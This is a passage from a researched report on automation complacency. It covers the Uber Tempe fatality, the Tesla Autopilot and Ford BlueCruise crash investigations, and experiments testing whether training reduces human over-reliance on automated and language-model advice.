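| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounded and the car planned to slow gently |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating her as a new object with no known direction, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that they did and trained its operators to look out for them, whereas the Army left a known fault in Patriot's software out of crew training.

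When the software recognised the emergency, it did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking. The delay was meant to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave her no alert. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

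The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

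### What the operator was doing

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and it streamed a television show throughout the drive. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked only after the impact.

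She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events, but its data showed no such activity. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash. This estimate makes some allowance for hindsight, because the agency did not assume that a person would have seen the pedestrian as early as the car's sensors did, when the car was still on a bend.

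The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she had started the show before the car reached a public road, so she was also deliberately violating Uber's ban on phones. Her experience may explain why she expected no consequences. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Even if the car failed to respond to a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000, she would have had a 93% chance of never seeing it happen (0.999^73 ≈ 0.93). On her first lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

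### What Uber did and failed to do

The operator had practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved into the road, and had passed a written test and a driving test. Uber had taught her to keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue and ruled out a lack of knowledge or experience as a factor. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award a few months before the crash.

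When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet made recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it. A second person could have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to watch the road. An operator would probably also have found it harder to follow a television show with a colleague beside her.

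Uber's cameras could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and the true number was probably higher because they checked so rarely. Uber retrained nine of the 18 and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

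The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In its report on the McCain, published the same year, the agency named the Navy's ineffective oversight as the probable cause and the crew's errors as contributing factors. The difference is partly justified, because the McCain's sailors had not learned how their controls worked, while Uber's operator knew her job and chose to watch something else. But Uber's failures affected every car it tested, so dismissing one operator would have left the next one just as poorly supervised.

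### The procedures Uber adopted afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It made several changes.

| Problem in Tempe | New practice |
|---|---|
| One operator did both jobs | Two operators, with the one in the driver's seat only watching and taking over |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings | A camera sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and sends a report to a supervisor |
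| The phone rule was part of a longer booklet | Each operator acknowledges a separate phone policy |
| Operators could drive for up to ten hours | No more than four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two |
| Testing at up to 45 mph | Testing at up to 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Volvo's emergency braking stays on |

Uber also lengthened operators' training on distraction, emergency manoeuvres and communication. It removed the one-second delay before braking and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

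These changes addressed the known failures, but their separate effects can't be judged because Uber made them together and also moved to a slower, shorter route. The NTSB said only that the second operator and the new camera began to address the oversight problems. Uber had cameras in the cars throughout, so it could have learned more by comparing how often operators looked away before and after the changes.

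Arizona had not required companies to submit an application to test automated cars with a person inside. The NTSB recommended that the state review each company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before issuing a permit. It also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, require developers to submit safety assessments, which the agency would then evaluate. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California.

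### Tesla's Autopilot and its recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the agency examined 956 crashes. It set aside more than half because there was too little data, Autopilot was off, another party was at fault or the crash was irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla struck something.

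When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and judged that Tesla's means of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that people could use so freely.

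Calling this misuse "foreseeable" places some of the responsibility on Tesla, because a company that can predict that drivers will stop watching the road has a chance to prevent it. The counts do not show how dangerous Autopilot was, because they do not include how far people drove with it or how often the same drivers crashed without it.

In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was an over-the-air software update. According to Teslarati, a news site for Tesla enthusiasts, the update added more prominent visual alerts, extra checks when the driver switches on automatic steering and while it is in use away from controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

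When NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened another to find out whether this remedy was adequate. One part of the update let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the control. This could reduce mode confusion, since drivers would be less likely to switch on cruise control alone and believe that the car was also steering. But NHTSA found that the feature was off by default, so owners had to find it in a menu. They could also switch it off again, and the agency's testers did so while driving.

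Tesla had also changed how the updated cars measured drivers' attentiveness and had issued other updates outside the recall for problems NHTSA had raised. Frequent updates can fix faults quickly, but they make it hard to tell whether the recall itself reduced crashes.

### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes eight days apart in 2024. BlueCruise's rules for owners differed considerably from Uber's rules for its operators at the time of the Tempe crash.

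| | Uber's test operator | BlueCruise owner |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | At least three weeks of training, with tests | Warnings in the owner's manual |
| Where the car drives itself | Mapped test routes, up to 45 mph | Hands-free on approved highways, up to 80 mph |
| Check on attention | Recordings that supervisors rarely watched | A camera that triggers an alert after five seconds of looking away |
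| Response to inattention | Retraining or dismissal, if anyone noticed | Stronger alerts, after which the car slows down |

The first crash happened at night in San Antonio, Texas. A Ford travelling at about 75 mph struck a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, and the Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol level was about four times the state's legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

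During the last five seconds, he looked at that screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between and after these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout because its timer restarted whenever it detected a forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could in principle look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this without triggering an alert. That driver's eyes would be off the road 96% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 540 feet (165 metres) between glances at the road.

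The driver did receive two alerts for longer glances, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. As in Tempe, the driver's account conflicted with the car's records, so studies that only ask drivers how attentive they are may miss much of their inattention.

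The driver of a car ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes quickly to avoid it, by her estimates five to 15 seconds before the Ford hit it. She was only one driver, and she narrowly missed the Honda herself, but her experience suggests that someone watching the road could have reacted in time.

The second crash happened in Philadelphia just after 3 a.m. A Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone struck a stationary car and pushed it into another. The drivers of both stationary cars died, one while standing outside and the other probably while getting out. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. A camera image showed her holding what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system recorded her as looking ahead for the last five seconds because it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking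 at a phone held in front of it. It was also not designed to detect impairment.

The NTSB found that distraction from overreliance on the automation was part of the probable cause of both crashes, as was impairment in Philadelphia. One contributing factor in San Antonio was that the car could not detect and respond to the stationary vehicle. In Philadelphia, one was that Ford had not properly integrated its speed controls with BlueCruise. According to Newsday, the Philadelphia driver was charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date at the end of March 2026.

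BlueCruise may have made it easier for her to use a phone, but she might also have driven drunk and too fast in a car without it. The crash is therefore weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio, where police found no signs that the Ford's driver was intoxicated.

### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

The NTSB can only make recommendations. It asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions, distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at a phone, and require automatic emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that reduces disengagement and misuse in all new cars with partial automation. Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, already requires cars to detect repeated glances away from the road for its top rating. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA's defects office also opened an investigation.

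In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a more capable system than Autopilot, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 the agency moved a probe of the system to an engineering analysis, a stage that usually comes before any recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). An open investigation does not establish that the cars have a defect.

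Regulators also lack good records of these crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Federal rules require carmakers to report certain crashes involving partial automation, but Ford's cars did not transmit airbag deployments to the company. A company with better data transmission may therefore report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring cars to record more data about partial automation. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

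### Training, cameras and limits on use

The Tempe crash shows that a driver can understand an automated car and still fail to watch it. Uber's training may still have been useful, since other operators who received it may have watched the road carefully. Uber checked too few recordings to know how many did.

Training might do more for owners who lack a specific piece of knowledge. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford feared that the car would otherwise mistake signs or bridges for stopped vehicles and brake suddenly in fast traffic. Ford did not expect the separate emergency braking system to respond reliably in such conditions either. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph restriction, so an owner who had read all of it could still have expected the car to slow down for the Honda.

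A short course could explain this in a minute, but the driver would have to act on it during an uneventful journey. The San Antonio crash came in the 26th minute of the drive, after the car had been doing most of the driving. A course should therefore be judged by measuring, months later, where drivers look and how quickly they take over, rather than by testing what they remember at the end of the lesson.

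Cameras measure attention more directly, but their value depends on how long they let a driver look away before issuing an alert. Ford's five-second rule would have done little about the operator's final glance down in Tempe. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, so the alert would have sounded about one second before it, just as she looked up. A two-second rule would have alerted her about four seconds before the impact. By the NTSB's figures, she could still have stopped in time if she had begun braking hard within two seconds of that alert.

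Even a rule that triggered an alert after five seconds of looking away would have caught some of the Uber operator's earlier glances, including one that lasted 26.5 seconds. If the alert had also gone to a supervisor, Uber might have discovered the television show before her second lap. Private owners have no supervisor, so Tesla's suspension of repeat offenders is a sensible addition. In San Antonio, the driver returned to the screen after two alerts in less than half a minute, and Ford's system treated each as a separate lapse.

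Stricter rules may trigger alerts for people who are driving well, because they also look away to check mirrors and road signs. The captain of the McCain stopped trusting his steering system's automated functions after repeated false alarms, and car owners could similarly switch off a system that interrupts them too often. Measuring the total time a driver has looked away over the past half-minute would be a reasonable compromise, because it would allow an occasional long glance but detect the pattern in San Antonio.

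Limits on where the system works do not depend on the driver's attention. Uber's software drove only on its mapped routes, and BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on approved roads. But both Ford crashes happened on approved roads, and the system remained available in the Philadelphia work zone despite the lower speed limit. The NTSB thought that at 45 mph the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

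A maximum speed of 65 mph would also have kept the cruise control able to respond to stationary vehicles, though it might still have failed to detect them. In San Antonio, where the speed limit was 70 mph, a car held to 65 might have been slower than the traffic around it. Ford could instead switch the system off at higher speeds, but owners would then have to drive manually, and some would still look at their screens. Such a limit would reduce crashes only if people drove more safely without the automation than with it.

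Carmakers are well placed to test these remedies. Ford already collects data on glances and alerts from a random selection of cars whose owners have agreed to share it. It could give some owners a short course, others a stricter alert, others both and the rest neither, then compare how long each group looks away from the road six months later.

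## Experiments on whether training reduces over-reliance on automation

Psychologists have tested over-reliance on automation in experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students in simulated cockpits and control rooms. More recently, researchers in medicine and education have tested people who take advice from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The experiments count errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem that the machine also failed to detect, and errors of commission, in which the person follows the machine's false advice although other available evidence contradicts it.

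In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Half had an automated aid that monitored the instruments, and half had only the instruments. The instruments were always correct. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended the wrong action. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it noticed 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students without it. Students with the aid followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time.

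### Telling people that the machine can fail

The simplest training is to warn people about automation bias. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues taught some students about this bias and the errors it causes. These students made fewer errors of commission than students who had not had the lesson, but no fewer errors of omission. One possible reason is that a strange instruction from the system can remind a person of the lesson, whereas nothing does so when an alarm fails to sound.

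In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline crews similar training and also tried display prompts to verify automated information. Neither had a detectable effect.

Designers can also put a warning next to each piece of advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a randomised online experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. The researchers tested a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model, so warned users probably rejected some good advice too.

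### Letting people meet failures in practice

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing an automated aid's failures reduces over-reliance more than being told about them. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants experienced rare failures of the aid, while the others were only told that it could fail. Participants could open the readings needed to verify a diagnosis before accepting it, and the researchers recorded how many they opened.

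The researchers knew how much checking each diagnosis required, so they could measure complacency directly. Participants who had experienced automation failures checked significantly more than the others, though still not always enough. Participants who followed a false recommendation tended to have checked the least.

The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained another 24 people with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm. These people monitored for missed alarms more carefully and made fewer errors of omission than people who had only heard that failures might occur. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully and made as many errors of commission. Hawley and Mares similarly worried that Patriot crews might learn to spot the false tracks of 2003 and miss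 the next kind.

The second finding is weaker than the first, because a small experiment can easily miss a real benefit. With 12 people in each group, researchers would usually fail to detect training that cut the share of people making an error from 50% to 25%.

A few failures of an automated aid may be enough to change people's behaviour. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*) varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was the first or second they had experienced. The aid's failures affected people more strongly than its good performance did. But these were laboratory sessions, and an operator may work for months after a training course without seeing the machine fail.

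### Why people who check still miss the error

People who check an automated aid's advice more can still miss that it is false. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguished three ways people come to follow false advice (an error of commission). Some leave relevant information unchecked. Others see the contradictory reading but give it too little weight, for example by deciding that the gauge must be faulty. Others look at the reading without taking in what it means.

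Training that increases checking mainly addresses the first problem. A supervisor who counts how many readings an operator opens would miss the other two. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there, so asking them afterwards whether they had checked would have given a misleading answer.

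Language models add another difficulty because they can supply the evidence people use to check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analyses 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a model's advice. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

| | No cited source seemed to support the advice | At least one source seemed to support it |
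|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians accepted advice more often when they thought its sources supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. A source can support a general statement about a disease without showing that a particular patient has it. However, the physicians rated the sources themselves, and those who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The results still suggest that teaching users to look for a supporting source could backfire unless they also learn to look for evidence against the answer.

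### Accountability and a second crew member

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested whether people check more carefully when they expect to justify their performance. In a study published in 2000, they told students that they would be accountable for different parts of the simulated flight task. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. The benefit depended on what students were accountable for, so a manager who holds staff accountable for speed should not expect the same result.

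In the 1998 study, however, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots already answer for their flying, so the experiment may have added little to their sense of accountability. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this does not show that an employer can create that feeling.

The experiments found no benefit from adding a second person. In the student study that tested lessons on automation bias, pairs missed as many problems as people working alone and were just as likely to follow false advice. Mosier and colleagues found that the bias persisted in professional crews too.

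A second person may assume that the first has checked, or may look at the same misleading display. On the Vincennes, the captain's air defence adviser passed on false reports of the aircraft's descent without checking his own display. These results do not show that a second person never helps. A fair test of separate duties, like those in Uber's two-person cars, would compare crews who divide the work that way with crews who share it.

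### What changed after 2010

The best-known review of the older research is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published in 2010. They concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

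The review sounds more discouraging than the evidence available at the time. In Manzey's own 2008 experiment, encountering automation failures reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Training can be worthwhile even if it prevents only some errors, and the review's wording makes this easy to overlook.

Later medical studies suggest that experts are often less affected than novices, though far from immune. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

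| Experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also reports a large protective effect of training level in a breast-imaging simulation, but with only 20 residents (doctors still in specialist training).

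These comparisons mostly concern skill at the underlying job. An experienced radiologist can see more in a mammogram and so has better grounds for disagreeing with an AI's suggestion. A short course on how AI fails does not provide that skill. Experience can also increase over-reliance. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that more experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission, possibly because years of reliable automation had taught them to expect an alarm whenever something was wrong.

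### Does knowing about AI help?

Some courses try to teach how AI works in general. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how such knowledge relates to reliance in a national security task. The 9,000 participants were adults from the general public in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each person judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary in ten rounds. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

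Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. They estimated that people with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle of the range and 16% for those at the top. The researchers interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

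The experiment did not teach anyone about AI, and people who know more about it also differ in other ways, so a little knowledge may not have caused the rise. If it did, a short introductory course could make people rely on AI more. The main measure also counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate is not necessarily over-reliance. Few people were near the top of the knowledge scale, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

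Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds in which AI advice contradicted a person's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of them.

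When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and AI background. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. The matched public barely responded to this information. A good course would teach operators to use evidence of a system's reliability in much this way.

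Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI contributed to the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were already better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. In the adjusted analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that lessons about AI caused the difference.

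*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* reports that hospital nurses in Romania who had earlier training in AI governance were more likely to use a warning system according to procedure. The link weakened after the researchers adjusted for the nurses' knowledge of the relevant law, and it was no longer statistically significant in a weighted analysis. Nurses who were already careful may have been more likely to seek training.

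### Trained physicians with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from summer 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Most chatbot users receive much less training.

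Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources. Half the physicians had the original recommendations available, and the other half had versions with deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians opened the AI's advice. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps.

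| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 14-point difference covers all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss was about 28 points.

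Flawed AI advice still misled these physicians after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The sample was small. The results include 44 participants, while the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.

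*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested whether access to a language model improved the reasoning of 60 physicians. All of them had training in AI, so the trial does not show whether training reduces over-reliance.

The same research group then tested an addition to training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The colour was based on ratings from three other language models.

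The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit may be substantial or quite small. The trial could not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, which gave physicians new information about where the errors were. The method would also be less useful for errors that all the models share. Still, the result suggests that training may work better when the display shows people which cases need attention.

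### Trained users against untrained users

A few studies compare trained and untrained users of language models. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) held a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. They then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, evaluating the answer and revising the prompt. The practice subjects differed from those in the later test.

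Two days later, 116 pupils (76 who had attended and 40 who had not) solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils did not know that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

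The workshop pupils rejected more of the poor prompts, while the difference in how often they rejected good ones was small enough to be chance. Their judgments of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, and their final scores were modestly higher. These are encouraging signs that a course can help people tell good prompts from poor ones instead of just making them suspicious.

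The school's timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test. The control pupils had no alternative lesson, so some of the benefit may have come from extra attention or practice with a chatbot. The study also did not measure errors of commission in the usual way, because a poor prompt leads to an inadequate answer more often than to a confident false recommendation.

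A shorter intervention had a worse result in a randomised experiment, reported in a 2025 preprint by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru. Some high-school students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted about half of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it made students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

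The longer course is only one possible explanation for the better result, because the two studies also differ in age group, task and design. Another is that Clerc's pupils practised judging answers, whereas Puppart and Aru's students only read about the problem. This would fit the experiments in which people who experienced failures checked more than those who had only heard about them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar combination of teaching and practice, in a pilot where second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

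Training in how to use AI productively may also increase over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a field experiment, published in 2023, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and others used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. With about 125 people in each group, the ten-point difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that lessons in prompting protect people from wrong answers. Employers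 who offer such lessons as safety training should test separately whether they do.

### People need to find out that the advice was wrong

People can learn from a failure only if they recognise it as one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers instructed some models always to argue for the correct answer and others always to argue for the wrong one. After each conversation, participants could change their answer, and only some then learned which answer was correct.

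With feedback, participants relied on a model with a good record 67% of the time and on one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, they did not learn to distrust the model that was consistently wrong, and relied on it 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was consistently right.

The questions were hard to check. In a preliminary test, people answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. In a process simulation, by contrast, an operator may notice that a repair was wrong because the fault continues. Many real tasks are more like the hard questions. A physician may never hear that a patient later received a different diagnosis elsewhere, and an analyst may never learn what a blurred photograph showed.

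This is a strong argument for training on old cases with known answers, since the trainer can correct people immediately. But Jones and colleagues did not test whether the lesson lasts. Their participants adjusted to one adviser over a few conversations, and might start over with another model or a new version of the same one.

### How much of this applies at work

Most of these tasks lasted minutes or hours, and the participants knew that researchers would examine their answers. Many participants were students with no responsibility for the outcome. Real operators have more at stake, but they also get tired, have other duties and work with the same machine for years. The studies of airline crews therefore deserve extra weight, and their results for warnings, imposed accountability and a second crew member were the most disappointing.

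The machines also failed far more often than most real systems do. They made errors in half of the physicians' cases and in 12 of the radiologists' 40. Such frequent errors keep reminding people to check, so the same training might do less in a job where the machine fails once a year. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

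High failure rates can also make indiscriminate distrust look harmless. Suppose a course makes people reject an extra 10% of all advice without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. If 50 of 100 recommendations are wrong, they reject five more wrong ones and five more correct ones. If only one is wrong, they reject about ten more correct ones and have a one-in-ten chance of catching the wrong one. Researchers should therefore report how training affects the use of both correct and wrong advice.

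Rejecting good advice does more harm in some settings than in others. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial of 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Those students would have lost little by ignoring the explanations, but the consultants and physicians who gain from AI on most of their work would lose more by ignoring it.

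Almost no experiments have retested people months after training. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, longer than in most of these experiments. The effect of a course may fade well before anyone needs it, as some skills that airline pilots rarely use do.

The table gives a judgment of how well the evidence supports each approach.

| Approach | Support for reducing over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Practice with failures of the machine | Moderate for more checking and fewer omissions, weak for resisting false advice |
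| Practice on cases with immediate feedback on the answer | Good for short-term adjustment to one adviser, untested over months |
| Workshop that includes practice in judging AI answers | Promising, but from one school study without random assignment |
| Warning, text or lecture alone | Weak and inconsistent, with some evidence that people reject more good advice |
| Training in writing prompts | None, and it may increase reliance on wrong answers |
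| Accountability for accuracy | Some among students, none when researchers imposed it on pilots |
| A second person with the same duties | None in the experiments with students or airline crews |
| Long experience of the underlying job | Fairly consistent in medical imaging, but a short course cannot supply it |

An employer choosing a course now would have the strongest grounds for combining the first two approaches. Trainees would work through realistic scenarios, some with false advice and some with missing alarms, and learn the right answer after each. Most scenarios should contain good advice, so that trainees who reject all advice also get answers wrong.

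## The US directive on autonomous weapons and other rules that require operator training

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the US armed services to train operators of autonomous weapons, certify that they have done so and keep the training up to date. Private employers, by contrast, can usually decide how to train the people who supervise their automated systems. The directive is internal policy, so it binds the department's own staff, but the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

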